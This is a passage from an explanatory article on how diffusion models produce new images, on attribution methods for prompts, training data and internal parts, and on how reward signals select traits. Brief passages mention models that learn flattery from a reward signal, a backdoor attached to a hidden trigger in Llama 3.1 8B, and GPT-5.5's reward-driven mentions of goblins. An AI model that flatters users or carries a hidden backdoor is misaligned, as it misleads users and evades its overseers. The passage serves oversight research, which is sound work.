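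A diffusion model can therefore produce new pictures only by falling short of its training objective. But falling short is not enough, since a model that produced pure noise would never copy anything either. *Understanding diffusion models requires rethinking (again) generalization* (Marion and Wu, 2026) distinguishes novelty (the absence of copying) from fidelity (how well the pictures match the real distribution of images). A good explanation of how these models produce new pictures has to account for both.

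### The case for architecture

Kamb and Ganguli (2024), in *An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models*, trace the novelty to two properties of convolutional networks, which process an image by sliding small filters across it. The first is locality, which means that the estimate for each pixel depends only on a patch of pixels around it. The second is equivariance, which means that shifting the input shifts the output in the same way, because the same filters apply at every position.

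Kamb and Ganguli worked out the best denoiser that has both properties. Its formula is still a weighted average, but each pixel now has its own average. The weights depend on how closely the patch around that pixel matches patches from any position in the training images. One corner of the picture can therefore move towards a patch from one training image while the middle moves towards a patch from another. Kamb and Ganguli call the result a patch mosaic.

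Their simplest example has two training images, one all black and one all white, and patches of 3 × 3 pixels. The perfect denoiser can produce only those two images, but the local one can produce any black and white pattern in which every pixel has the majority colour of the patch centred on it. Stripes two pixels wide meet this condition. The number of such patterns grows exponentially with the size of the image.

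This account makes predictions about individual pictures. Kamb and Ganguli gave their formula and a trained network the same starting noise and compared the results. They used collections of small images showing handwritten digits (MNIST), clothing, everyday objects and animals (CIFAR-10), and celebrity faces (CelebA). For the network that fitted best on each collection, the median r² was between 0.94 and 0.96, where 1 would be a perfect match. The formula even reproduced the networks' mistakes, such as trousers with three legs. Late in the process the patches are less than about five pixels wide, so the calculation for one part of a garment does not take into account how many legs are forming elsewhere.

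These results are impressive, but Kamb and Ganguli had to calibrate the patch size on the trained networks at each noise level, so their theory does not explain how local a network will be. The formula also fit less well for a network with attention, which can use information from the whole image. Its median r² there was about 0.77, still above the perfect denoiser's 0.48 on the same pictures. In a 2025 talk, Kamb and Ganguli showed an image of a three-eyed dog that a network with attention had generated. The eyes lined up with features in their formula's output, which suggests that local patches still matter in such networks.

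### The case for data

Lukoianov, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Locality in Image Diffusion Models Emerges from Data Statistics*, agree that trained networks are often local but think the locality comes from the data. They had good reason to doubt that it comes from the architecture. The U-Net, a convolutional network common in diffusion models, can usually draw on the entire image, and diffusion transformers generate new pictures without any built-in locality.

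Their argument uses the best linear denoiser, known to engineers as the Wiener filter. Each pixel of its estimate is a weighted sum of the noisy pixels, with the same weights for every picture. The filter breaks a picture down into principal components, which are patterns of pixels that tend to vary together across the training images. It multiplies the amount of each pattern by

λ² / (λ² + σ²),

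where λ² is the pattern's variance in the training data. At a noise variance of 1, a pattern with a variance of 9 keeps 90% of its strength and one with a variance of 0.1 keeps only 9%.

The Wiener filter has no convolutions, so any locality in it must come from the data. On CIFAR-10 it relies mostly on nearby pixels, because neighbouring pixels in ordinary photographs tend to have similar colours. Lukoianov and colleagues then measured how much changing each input pixel affected the central pixel of a trained network's estimate. The U-Net and the transformer gave similar patterns, and both resembled the Wiener filter's. On centred faces, the patterns were less local and depended on the pixel's position. For example, the estimate for a pixel near one eye could depend on the other eye.

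Their best evidence comes from an experiment in which they changed the data. They added a W shape in a random colour to every CIFAR-10 image, faintly in one version and more strongly in another, and trained U-Nets from scratch. The networks' estimates then depended on pixels throughout the W, including distant ones. The architecture had not changed, so the edit to the data must have caused the new pattern.

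Lukoianov and colleagues also replaced Kamb and Ganguli's square patches with the sets of pixels that the Wiener filter relies on most, which they could calculate from the dataset alone. The first version of their paper compared several formulas with a trained U-Net by average r²:

| Method | CIFAR-10 | Centred faces | MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect denoiser | −0.55 | 0.40 | 0.19 |
| Wiener filter | 0.41 | 0.82 | 0.47 |
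| Kamb and Ganguli's formula | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.28 |
| Lukoianov and colleagues' formula | 0.59 | 0.90 | 0.49 |
| A second U-Net with a different random start | 0.85 | 0.98 | 0.97 |

The data-based formula beats the other formulas on all three collections, even in the final version of the paper, which gives Kamb and Ganguli's formula higher scores on faces and MNIST. The second U-Net sets a realistic upper limit, and on MNIST the data-based formula still scores far below it. Kamb and Ganguli reported a median of 0.90 for their own U-Net on CIFAR-10, compared with 0.30 here. Both teams used U-Nets without attention, so the gap must come from other details of the networks or the comparison. The gap is a reason not to treat any of these scores as a general measure of how much architecture explains.

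Models that other researchers had already built provide further support for the data explanation. *The Emergence of Reproducibility and Generalizability in Diffusion Models* (2023) compared several popular U-Nets and transformers that had stopped copying. They produced similar images from the same starting noise, despite differences in architecture and training procedure. *A Random Matrix Theory Perspective on the Consistency of Diffusion Models* (2026) finds that the mean and covariance of the training data alone account for much of the agreement between separately trained models.

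However, the data-based account does not explain why networks rely on the correlations between pixels instead of copying the training images. The images contain both those correlations and every detail of every picture. The perfect denoiser uses only the images, and it copies them. The Wiener filter relies on the correlations because it is restricted to weighted sums, which is a fact about its architecture. In the final version of their paper, Lukoianov and colleagues leave a role for architectures, but say that it is mainly "to capture locality patterns inherent in the data".

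### The same 1,000 faces in five networks

Levine and Weiss (2026) ran the opposite experiment in *Diffusion Models, Denoiser Architecture and Creativity*. They trained five versions of a U-Net on the same 1,000 faces from CelebA. A U-Net shrinks the image in several steps, known as pooling, and then enlarges it again. More pooling lets each output pixel depend on a larger area of the input. All five networks started from the same noise.

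| Network | Pictures |
|---|---|
| Standard, with three pooling layers | New and fairly realistic faces |
| Four pooling layers | Mostly copies of training images |
| Two pooling layers | Highly distorted faces |
| Fewer channels, so each layer computes fewer features | Blurred faces |
| Circular padding, which joins opposite edges of the image | Pictures that ignore where features belong |

The training images were the same every time, so their statistics can't explain these differences. This is strong evidence that the data alone doesn't explain how image generators produce new pictures.

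Levine and Weiss's evidence against Kamb and Ganguli is weaker than they suggest. On the architectural account, larger patches should bring a network closer to the perfect denoiser and therefore to copying its training images, while very small patches should produce incoherent pictures. The account also covers circular padding, because pixels lose information about their position when the image has no borders. The blurred faces are harder to explain this way, because that network's pixels could draw on the same area as the standard network's.

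Levine and Weiss also tried networks with no convolutions, in which information passes through a layer of limited width. The network copied the training images when this width was 1,000, equal to the number of images. At widths of 500 and 100, it produced new pictures, although these lost detail. Restrictions other than locality can therefore prevent copying.

All these neural networks passed through the 1,000 images 500 times, but the length of training also affects whether a network copies. Marion and Wu trained U-Nets on between 2,048 and 16,384 images from CIFAR-10. The training time before copying began grew in proportion to the number of images, and larger networks began copying sooner. Levine and Weiss's standard U-Net might therefore have copied too with longer training, and the one with four pooling layers might have produced new faces if training had stopped earlier. A split between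 architecture and data leaves out training time. Marion and Wu think models with very large training sets rarely copy largely because developers stop training long before copying would begin.

### What a linear denoiser learns from its data

Levine and Weiss also prove how architecture and data combine in a simple case. If the denoiser is linear, the diffusion model generates a Gaussian distribution with the same mean and covariance as the training data. A Gaussian is a bell curve, extended here to many pixels at once. The covariance measures how much each pixel varies and how closely each pair of pixels varies together.

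The reasoning is easiest to follow for an image with one pixel. Let its brightness x have mean m and variance v in the training data, and let y be x plus noise with variance s². A linear denoiser has the form a + by. The slope with the smallest squared error is the covariance of x and y divided by the variance of y. Because the noise is independent of x, that slope is v/(v + s²), and the best linear denoiser is

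D(y) = m + (y − m) × v/(v + s²).

Only m and v appear in this formula, so two datasets with the same mean and variance give the same denoiser, however else they differ.

If x came from a Gaussian with mean m and variance v, D would be the best denoiser, linear or not. A diffusion model that uses the best denoiser for a distribution reproduces that distribution, so one that uses D must produce this Gaussian, whatever its training data looked like.

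Following the pixel as the noise falls confirms this. In the standard noise-removal procedure without added randomness, y changes with the noise level s at the rate

dy/ds = (y − D(y))/s = s(y − m)/(v + s²).

In the solution, y − m stays proportional to √(v + s²). If the process starts at noise level S and ends at zero, each starting value's distance from m is multiplied by √(v/(v + S²)). The starting values are Gaussian with variance v + S², so the final values are Gaussian with variance v.

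For a full image, the same calculation applies to each principal component separately. The Kempner Institute's *The Hidden Linear Structure in Diffusion Models and its Application* explains that the amount of each feature in the final picture is a fixed factor times how well the starting noise happens to line up with that feature.

Two invented datasets of one-pixel images show the consequence. In dataset A, half the images have brightness 4 and half have 6. In dataset B, one in eight has brightness 3, six in eight have 5 and one in eight has 7. Both datasets have a mean brightness of 5 and a variance of 1.

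| | Linear denoiser | Perfect denoiser |
|---|---|---|
| Dataset A | Bell curve around 5, variance 1 | 4 or 6 |
| Dataset B | Bell curve around 5, variance 1 | 3, 5 or 7 |

Switching the training data from A to B changes nothing if the denoiser is linear and changes the output completely if it is perfect, so the effect of the data depends on the architecture. The linear model trained on A also produces brightness values near 5 more often than any others, although no image in A has that brightness, so its outputs are new but not faithful to the data.

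Levine and Weiss checked the theorem with two sets of points that they had designed to have the same mean and covariance, one in two clusters and the other in three. They also trained a linear denoiser on CelebA, used its pictures to train a second linear denoiser, and gave both the same noise. The two models produced very similar pictures, even though the second had never been trained on a real photograph.

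In this simple case, the architecture determines which statistics of the data matter, and the data determine their values. Levine and Weiss extend the result to denoisers that are polynomials of degree d, whose outputs depend only on the first 2d moments of the data. These moments are averages of products of up to 2d pixel values. A linear denoiser has d = 1, so it uses two moments, and a cubic one uses six. When they trained a polynomial denoiser of degree 27 on the faces, it produced some near-copies and some new pictures. The perfect denoiser, at the far end of this series, depends on every statistic. Nobody has such a theorem for a full U-Net, so it is only a plausible analogy to say that architecture and data play the same roles there.

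### Pictures made from a few colours

*A Boltzmann Kernel for Discrete Diffusion* (Bechara, Neogi and colleagues, 2026) extended the architectural account to discrete diffusion, where each position holds one of a fixed set of symbols, such as eight colours, and noise replaces some of them with random ones. Here too, the perfect denoiser copies its training examples. In the paper's tests, every run ended with more than 98.8% of its symbols matching the closest training example.

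Locality and equivariance again replace copying with a comparison of patches. Each training patch gets a weight of exp(−βd), where d is the number of positions at which it differs from the noisy patch, and β rises as the noise falls. Bechara and colleagues compared this formula with convolutional networks they trained on 5,000 images. For CIFAR-10 in eight colours, the network and the formula gave the same most likely colour 92% of the time with 3 × 3 patches, 89% with 5 × 5 and 82% with 7 × 7.

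The decline probably comes from a shortage of data. In eight colours, there are 8⁹, or about 134 million, possible patches of 3 × 3 pixels, but 8⁴⁹, or more than 10⁴⁴, of 7 × 7. Training images can cover only a tiny fraction of the larger patches. The gap between the network and the formula also narrowed when Bechara and colleagues used more images. So although they derived the formula from two architectural restrictions, it predicts a network well only when the data cover the patches densely enough.

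Noise can also hide symbols instead of replacing them. The ideal local denoiser would then use only training patches that match every visible symbol, and it would produce no output if none matched. Real networks still produce output in such cases. To imitate them, Bechara and colleagues had to fit β to the networks' behaviour, which gave a closer match than the exact rule in eight of nine settings. They suspect that β depends on both the architecture and the training process, but they have no theory that predicts its value.

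### When it makes sense to ask which matters more

Two components interact when the effect of changing one depends on the state of the other. Kamb and Ganguli's results include a clear example. They tested a U-Net and a ResNet on several datasets. In the ResNet, each output pixel could depend on at most a 17 × 17 patch of the 32 × 32 face images. On digits, clothing and CIFAR-10, the formula that ignores a pixel's position, except near the borders, best matched the pictures from both networks. On faces, it still best matched the ResNet's pictures, but the U-Net's fitted a formula in which every pixel's position matters. The U-Net's faces were also better structured than the ResNet's.

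The U-Net could determine its pixels' positions because they had access to the image borders. But it apparently did so only when trained on faces, perhaps because eyes and mouths appear in much the same places in every photograph. Making full use of position required both a suitable architecture and suitable data, so, as with the invented flattery scores, no percentage of the effect belongs to one component alone. Shapley values, a popular rule for dividing joint effects, would still produce percentages, but those percentages would partly reflect the choice of rule.

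Interaction also explains how both sides could find good evidence. Lukoianov and colleagues found that the data mattered when they edited it and kept the U-Net fixed, and Levine and Weiss found that the architecture mattered when they edited the U-Net and kept the data fixed. Each experiment supports a claim about the component it varied, but neither shows that the other component matters less. The experiments also explain different things, since the W experiment explains why a network relies on some pixels and not others, while the experiment with 1,000 faces explains why one network copies and another does not.

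Whether architecture or data matters more depends on which changes are being compared. For a developer with a large image collection, replacing a standard U-Net with a transformer will probably alter the pictures less than switching to a very different collection would. With only 1,000 faces to train on, one extra pooling layer can determine whether the model produces new faces or copies of the training images.

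The question of whether architecture or data matters more also has an answer when one of them makes no difference anywhere in the range under consideration. If two models both use linear denoisers and their datasets share a mean and covariance, any difference between the distributions they generate must come from something other than the data. If swapping one architecture for another has about the same effect on every dataset, researchers can reasonably compare the size of that effect with the effect of changing the data. But they can establish that the effect is consistent only by testing combinations of architectures and datasets.

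An overseer who wants to know whether an image generator will reproduce private photographs would gain little from ranking the components. The dataset shows which photographs the model could copy, but whether it copies them depends on the combination of the number of training images, the network and the length of training. The overseer therefore also needs to compare the finished model's pictures with the training images.

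## How attribution methods score prompts, training examples and internal parts

The image generators in the dispute over architecture and data were small enough to retrain many times. Large language models rarely are, so researchers usually calculate attribution scores for the prompts, training examples or internal parts of one finished model. These scores can help an overseer decide which words, examples or parts to look at first, but they can't show whether the prompt mattered more than the training data, because each kind of score measures the effect of a different change.

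### Three targets and three techniques

Separate research communities, each with its own vocabulary, developed these attribution methods. *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2025) argues that the methods differ mainly in what they score: the features of the input (for a chatbot, the words of the prompt), the training examples or the internal parts of the network. Researchers use perturbation, gradients and linear approximation for all three.

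| Technique | Prompt | Training examples | Internal parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perturbation | Delete a word and rerun the model | Delete an example and retrain | Switch off a part and rerun the model |
| Gradients | Measure how steeply the output responds to each word | Compare how the example and the output each pull on the weights | Measure how steeply the output responds to the part's activity |
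| Linear approximation | Delete random sets of words and fit an additive formula | Train on random subsets and fit an additive formula | Switch off random sets of parts and fit an additive formula |

Perturbation is the most direct technique, but the compute it needs depends on what is changed. Deleting a word or switching off a part takes one more run of the model, while deleting a training example means training the model again. Gradients need much less compute because they estimate the effect of a large change from the slope at the current point, but the estimate is inaccurate when the response is curved.

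### One prediction, three sets of scores

A model with a single weight is enough to show what the scores measure. Let the model be y = wx, and fit it by least squares to the points (1, 1), (2, 2) and (1, 3). The best weight is

w = Σxy / Σx² = (1 + 4 + 3) / (1 + 4 + 1) = 4/3,

so at x = 3 the model predicts 4. Here the input x = 3 plays the part of a prompt, w is an internal part and the three points are the training examples. Each score in this table is 4 minus the prediction after the change.

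| Change | New prediction | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Set the input to zero | 0 | 4 |
| Set the weight to zero | 0 | 4 |
| Remove (1, 1) and refit | 4.2 | −0.2 |
| Remove (2, 2) and refit | 6 | −2 |
| Remove (1, 3) and refit | 3 | 1 |

The input and the weight each score 4, the full value of the prediction, because the prediction is their product and is zero if either is zero. The scores for the training points add up to −1.2. These scores cannot be converted into shares of one prediction.

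The ranking within the data is still useful for choosing which point to remove, (1, 3) to lower the prediction at x = 3 or (2, 2) to raise it. The weight's score is four times that of (1, 3), but this doesn't mean the weight mattered four times as much. The weight's score compares the model with one whose weight is zero, which nobody would use, while the point's score compares it with a model trained on the other two points. The training points also affect the prediction only through the weight, so their scores and the weight's score partly measure the same effect.

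### Influence functions

The scores for the three points come from the leave-one-out method. Researchers train a model on all the examples, remove one, retrain and record the difference, then repeat this for every other example. Scoring the 2.1 million fine-tuning examples in the Olmo 3 recipe this way would require fine-tuning the model another 2.1 million times.

Influence functions are a tool from statistics that Koh and Liang adapted to neural networks in 2017 to avoid this retraining. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, give the standard formula, which for a training example z and an output z′ is

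I(z, z′) = g(z′)ᵀ H⁻¹ g(z).

The calculation has three steps:

1. Find g(z′), the gradient for the output. It lists how much the model's error on that output would change if each weight rose slightly.
2. Find g(z), the same list for the training example.
3. Multiply the two lists together, using H⁻¹ to allow for how firmly the rest of the training data holds each weight in place. H, the Hessian, measures how sharply the training error curves around the final weights.

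A positive score means that training on the example should have reduced the error on the output. The same method can estimate contributions to a prediction. In the one-weight model, the prediction rises by 3 for each unit of w, a point pulls on w with strength x(y − wx), and the curvature is Σx² = 6. Each point's estimated contribution is therefore

3 × x(y − wx) / 6,

which gives −0.17 for (1, 1), −0.67 for (2, 2) and 0.83 for (1, 3). Two of these are close to the leave-one-out scores, but the estimate for (2, 2) is only a third of the true −2. Removing that point reduces the curvature from 6 to 2, and the formula still divides by 6. In a large dataset a single example barely affects the curvature, so this particular error shrinks.

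Sindlinger and colleagues point out that the formula also assumes training has reached a true minimum of the error, but developers of neural networks rarely train for that long. The usual corrections move the estimate away from the leave-one-out effect. Even exact leave-one-out scores depend heavily on the random choices in training, so the effect of one example can be hard to separate from the effect of training again.

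### Shapley values

Removing one item at a time also misses combinations. Shapley values, which come from game theory, allow for them by considering every possible set of items. For d items, the score of item i is

φᵢ = (1/d) Σ [f(S ∪ {i}) − f(S)] / C(d − 1, |S|).

The sum covers every set S of the other items, f(S) is the output when only the items in S are present, and C(d − 1, |S|) is the number of sets of the same size as S. An equivalent procedure is easier to follow:

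1. Put the items in some order and start with none of them.
2. Add them one by one and record how much the output changes when item i arrives.
3. Repeat this for every order and take the average change.

If a model with no data predicts 0, the point (1, 3) raises the prediction from 0 to 9 in the two of six possible orders where it comes first. When it comes second, it raises the prediction from 3 to 6 if (1, 1) came first and from 3 to 4.2 if (2, 2) did. In the two orders where it comes third, it raises the prediction from 3 to 4. The average increase is (9 + 9 + 3 + 1.2 + 1 + 1)/6, or about 4.03.

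| Training point | Leave-one-out | Influence function | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | −0.2 | −0.17 | 0.43 |
| (2, 2) | −2 | −0.67 | −0.47 |
| (1, 3) | 1 | 0.83 | 4.03 |
| Sum | −1.2 | 0 | 4 |

Shapley values always add up to the difference between the output with every item and the output with none, which is a large part of their appeal. They also give equal scores to interchangeable items and zero to items that never make a difference. But in the table, the ranking depends on the method even within one target. By size of effect, (2, 2) comes first under leave-one-out and (1, 3) under the other two, while the score for (1, 1) changes sign. Leave-one-out is the relevant score for someone deciding whether to remove one point from this dataset, because the Shapley value also averages in the effects of adding the point to smaller datasets that nobody plans to use.

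Shapley values add up, so they can put a prompt and training data on a common scale, but they don't settle which contributed more. The scores depend on how the data is divided. If the input and the whole dataset count as two items, each gets 2. If the three points in the dataset count as separate items, the input gets 3.35 and the points get 0.65 between them, even though the model is the same. A prompt of 20 words and a dataset of millions of examples would raise the same problem.

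Exact Shapley values require a lot of computation. A twenty-word prompt has more than a million subsets of words, and scoring training examples requires a new training run for each subset. Practical methods therefore estimate the values from a sample of subsets.

### Ablation and activation patching

Ablation scores an internal part by replacing its activity during a normal run and measuring the resulting change in the output. The replacement can be zero, the part's average activity over many prompts, or its activity on a different prompt.

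Activation patching compares two prompts. A common test sentence is "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to", which should end with "Mary". If Mary gives the apple instead, the right ending is "John". The procedure, as Zhang and colleagues describe it, uses three runs:

1. Run the model on the original prompt and save the activity of its parts.
2. Run it on the altered prompt.
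3. Run the altered prompt again, but give one part the activity saved from the original run, and measure how far the output moves back.

Suppose the model's preference for "Mary" over "John" is 3 on the original prompt and −3 on the altered one. If restoring one attention head raises the preference to 0, that head recovers half of the difference. Restoring a part tests whether its activity is enough to bring the answer back while the rest of the network processes the altered prompt. Ablating it in the original run tests whether the model needs it to give the answer, and a part can pass one test and fail the other.

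Exact patching needs a separate run for every part. Attribution patching, a gradient method, estimates all the effects at once from two forward passes and one backward pass, the kind of calculation that finds gradients during training. If a part's activity changes by δ and M is the output measure, the estimate is the slope of M multiplied by δ. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, show that most of the error comes from curvature, and that a second term can correct much of it:

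change in M ≈ ∇M · δ + ½ δᵀHδ.

H is the curvature of M with respect to the part's activity. If M were the square of the activity a, raising a from 1 to 3 would raise M by 8. Attribution patching would multiply the slope at a = 1, which is 2, by the change in a, which is also 2, and estimate an increase of 4. The curvature term adds the remaining 4.

### Putting parts, data and training steps in one sum

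Eichin, Du and colleagues (2025), in *ExPLAIND*, combined two of the targets and added training steps. Their method, which they presented at the ICML machine learning conference in 2026, uses the fact that training changes a model in small steps. At each step, each example in the batch pushes each weight a little. Multiplying that push by the sensitivity of the output to the weight gives a small contribution c, and the contributions add up to the final output:

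f(x) = f₀(x) + Σ c(step, weight, example) + Σ r(step, weight).

Here f₀ is the output before training and r is the effect of weight decay, a rule that shrinks the weights at every step. Adding up the contributions over steps and examples gives a score for each weight, while adding over steps and weights gives a score for each example.

Suppose the one-weight model starts at w = 0 and takes one training step of size 1/6, without weight decay. The three points push the weight up by 1/6, 4/6 and 3/6, so it lands exactly on 4/3. Multiplying each push by the input of 3 gives contributions of 0.5, 2 and 1.5, which add up to the prediction of 4. The weight's score is also 4, because it is the sum of the same three contributions. ExPLAIND therefore shows how data and weights are connected, but it does not divide credit between them.

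The scores also depend on the course of training. A second step of the same size leaves the weight at 4/3, because the pushes from the three points now cancel out. The model is therefore unchanged, but each point's push still counts towards its score, so the contributions become 0.33, 1.33 and 2.33, and the point (1, 3) overtakes (2, 2).

The decomposition reproduced every decision of two small image classifiers and a small transformer when Eichin and colleagues calculated the sensitivities finely enough. They then used it to study how the transformer learned to add numbers and give the remainder after division by 113. The transformer memorised its training examples within about 800 steps but took 1,939 to solve every new one. ExPLAIND's results suggested that the middle layers first built a general representation of the numbers, and that the outer layers then adjusted to it. In an experiment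 that supported this, the researchers copied the trained middle layers into a network with otherwise random weights, and it learned to solve new examples within 200 steps.

The largest model they tested was EuroLLM, a language model with 1.7 billion weights. The scores suggested two phases of pretraining. Early improvements came mainly from layers that process each token separately, and attention contributed more after about step 60,000. But the team had only 37 checkpoints and did not score the original training examples. Instead, they simulated one training step at each checkpoint on a newly sampled batch of text and accounted very accurately for the small change it caused. This shows that the calculation works at that size, but not that it can trace a chatbot's habit back to particular documents.

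Eichin and colleagues say that their scores are not causal. They tested on small image datasets whether the data scores could predict the effect of removing examples. The scores did about as well as an older gradient method, TracIn, and slightly worse than another, TRAK, but none of the methods they tried did well. Applying ExPLAIND in full often takes about as much computation as training the model.

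### Redundancy and self-repair

Ablation can miss an important part if another part can do the same job. Suppose two attention heads can each produce a flattery score of 8 without the other. Switching off either one leaves the flattery score at 8, so ablation gives each head an attribution score of zero, even though switching off both would end the flattery.

Shapley values would give each head 4. They would also give 4 each to the reward for flattery and the inviting prompt in the earlier invented example, where flattery needed both. Removing either of those ends the flattery, but removing one of the two heads has no effect. An overseer who sees only the two scores can't tell which situation applies.

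Real networks also compensate for damage, which researchers call self-repair. *Copy Suppression* (2023) studied GPT-2 Small, an early language model, after ablation of three heads that copy the right name into sentences like the one about Mary and John. Later heads made up for some of the loss, and two of them accounted for 39% of this repair. These two normally suppress a name that earlier heads have promoted, so they suppress it less after the ablation.

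*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) measured the effect more widely in Pythia-1B, a model with about a billion weights, over a million tokens of text. Many heads in the later layers had such backups, but they compensated imperfectly, leaving a small, noticeable change. So a low ablation score is weak evidence that a part doesn't matter, while a high score is much stronger evidence that it does.

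Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) found a possible sign of the same problem in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods. They trained a model to contain a known circuit, meaning a set of connected parts that performs a task, and checked how often each method ranked a true connection above a false one. The best gradient method did so 81% of the time. Exact patching of one connection at a time did so 28% of the time, less than the 44% for random scores. Mueller and colleagues suggest that effects measured one connection at a time may not predict what happens when many connections are removed together. They also ran exact patching on fewer examples because it is slow, so redundancy may not be the main reason for its low score.

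Training data can be redundant in the same way. If 50 documents state a fact, deleting one will probably make no difference, and all 50 could get leave-one-out scores near zero. Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026) warn in *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* that influence functions may miss such groups. Removing whole groups helps, but someone must first suspect which items belong together.

### Choices that change the scores

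Every removal score needs a baseline, which is whatever replaces the thing removed. In the one-weight model, replacing the input with zero gave a score of 4. Replacing it with the average training input, 4/3, gives 2.22. The first score compares the input with nothing and the second with a typical input, so both are valid.

The choice of baseline can have a much larger effect in language models. Mueller and colleagues tested circuits by keeping only the highest-scoring connections, ablating the rest and measuring how far the behaviour departed from the full model's, with 0 as a perfect result. On the Mary and John task in GPT-2, one gradient method scored 0.03 when it used activity from an altered prompt as the baseline and 0.29 when it used average activity. Random circuits scored 0.75. The altered-prompt baseline had an advantage because the test also used altered prompts, which confirms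 that the baseline has to suit the question. If the altered prompt contains a random name, the experiment tests how the model distinguishes the right person from a stranger, and it may pick out different parts.

The researcher must also choose which feature of the output to explain. *Which Influence Are We Estimating?* (2026) tested methods on models with a backdoor, a behaviour that training attaches to a hidden trigger. One test used a gradient method to find the training examples responsible for a backdoor in Llama 3.1 8B. The method scored 0.10 when used to explain the error on the whole response, no better than random scores (about 0.11), but 0.30 when used to explain how strongly the model preferred its answer. An overseer tracing flattery would similarly need a measure of flattery itself, since the probability of a whole reply also reflects its grammar, topic and length.

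The reliability of influence scores depends partly on which layers are used to calculate them. *First is Not Really Better Than Last* (2025) found that the middle attention layers of a language model often gave more reliable scores than the first layers, which earlier work had recommended.

### What gets no score

The usual attribution methods don't score the architecture or the reward signal. A score for an attention head describes what its trained weights do in that network. It doesn't show what a network of a different design would have learned, although Zhang and colleagues write that scores for internal parts illuminate "architectural roles".

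The scores for the one-weight model also leave out the architecture and the rule for measuring error. The model has no intercept, so its line must pass through the origin. With an intercept, the best fit to the same three points is a flat line, and the prediction at x = 3 falls from 4 to 2. If training minimised the absolute differences between predictions and data instead of their squares, w would be 1 and the prediction would be 3. Each change affects the prediction at least as much as removing (1, 3) does.

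A component left out of the scoring is easy to overlook because a ranking always has something at the top. If OpenAI had scored only GPT-5.5's fine-tuning examples for their effect on its mentions of goblins, the examples full of creatures might well have come first. The ranking would not have shown that a reward signal was probably the reason many of those examples were in the data. Finding out what a reward signal favours takes other methods. Shapley values make the omission harder to notice because they add up to the full difference in output, so nothing appears to be missing.

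ExPLAIND covers a little more, as it gives weight decay its own term. Researchers could also score a reward signal by removing it and retraining, but attribution methods are meant to avoid such compute-intensive experiments. At a minimum, anyone who publishes a ranking could list the components it does not cover.

### How accurate the scores are on language models

Scores for prompts are the easiest to check, because anyone who can run the model can delete a passage and look at the new answer. *Did the Model Use That?* (2026) uses this test to label which information in a prompt influenced an answer. Chatbots choose tokens partly at random, so it takes several runs to be confident that a deletion caused the change. A passage can also look unimportant because the prompt repeats its information elsewhere.

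For internal parts, Zhang and Wang compared attribution patching, which estimates each part's effect, with exact patching on 14 combinations of model and task, using models of up to 9 billion weights. Across these combinations, the average error for the five parts with the largest true effects was between 7% and 69% of the range of true effects. The error was generally largest when the task was recalling facts. In GPT-2, one attention head ranked seventh by exact patching but 27th by attribution patching.

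A curvature correction reduced the error from 20% to 3.5% for Llama 3.1 8B on the Mary and John task, but only from 53% to 49% on facts. These figures measure how closely a method that needs less compute approximates exact patching. If self-repair hides a part from exact patching, even a perfect approximation will miss it.

Training examples are the hardest to score accurately. Sindlinger and colleagues tested attribution methods on models with GPT-2's design, trained on up to 5.6 billion tokens. They removed every training sentence they could find with a certain property, such as a grammatical construction or the two names in a fact, and trained a second model on the rest. They then kept only the test questions that the full model answered correctly and the second model didn't. The removed sentences must have mattered for these questions, so a good method should rank them highly.

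| What the model had learned | Removed sentences among the ten highest-scoring, best method |
|---|---|
| "There are few cars", not "There are all cars" | 86% |
| "The boy hurt himself", not "herself" | 30% |
| Facts, from a mixed collection of texts | 35% |
| Facts, from Wikipedia | 26% |

These results are much better than chance, since the methods searched about five million sentences. Some of the other high-scoring sentences were also relevant, such as "the boy hurt his knee" for the sentence about "himself". But for facts from Wikipedia, 66% of one leading method's top-ranked sentences contained only one of the two names. An overseer looking for where a model learned that Paris is the capital of France would mostly get sentences that mention Paris or France but not both.

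Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, tested attribution methods on a more recent model, Qwen3.5-4B. They fine-tuned it on invented facts, so they knew which documents had taught it each fact. TRAK found about 90% of the right documents when one document stated each fact, but fewer than 10% when 50 did. With the same change, the share found by EK-FAC, another leading method, fell from 70% to 45%. Adding irrelevant documents worded like the test questions reduced TRAK's success almost to zero.

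This happens partly because a document's score averages over all its tokens, although only a few of them state the fact. The gradient of the standard training error also shrinks in proportion to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model gives a token, so a fact that the model has learned well adds almost nothing to the score. Yu and colleagues removed the 1 − p factor and counted only the highest-scoring tokens in each document. Across six methods, this raised the average success rate by 35 to 72 percentage points.

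The improvement also held up under retraining, on another set of facts. Deleting the documents that EK-FAC ranked highest and retraining the model reduced its accuracy on those facts by 30%. With the corrected scores, the reduction was 46%. For TRAK, removing the 1 − p factor increased the reduction from 8% to 40%. This is good evidence that the corrected methods find documents that matter, at least for short facts that a model learns in fine-tuning. Nobody has shown the same for a broad habit such as flattery in a model that has gone through pretraining, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.

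A simple word-matching program also did well throughout the tests with invented facts, because each fact came with distinctive words. An overseer who wants to know where a model picked up a false claim about a named person could reasonably start with an ordinary text search, which takes little computation. Attribution scores are more useful when the behaviour has no obvious keywords, but that is also when it is hardest to tell whether the scores are right by reading the highest-scoring documents.

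## How to measure which traits a reward signal selects for

A reward signal works by making some of the model's own outputs more common. The usual attribution methods give it no score, so overseers need another way to measure its effect. They can count traits, which are recurring features of a model's behaviour such as flattery or mentions of goblins, and work out which ones the reward will make more frequent. Biologists already have mathematics for this, because natural selection also acts on existing variants.

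### The selection equation

In the simplest case, each output gains probability in proportion to how far its reward lies above the average. For an output y with probability π(y) and reward r(y),

dπ(y)/dt = π(y) × (r(y) − r̄),

where r̄ is the average reward and t is the amount of training. Let p be the rate of a trait, r₁ the average reward of outputs that have it, and r₀ the average reward of outputs that don't. The equation for the trait takes three steps:

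1. Adding up the changes for all outputs with the trait gives dp/dt = p(r₁ − r̄).
2. The average reward is r̄ = pr₁ + (1 − p)r₀, so r₁ − r̄ = (1 − p)(r₁ − r₀).
3. Writing g for the reward gap, r₁ − r₀, gives dp/dt = p(1 − p)g.

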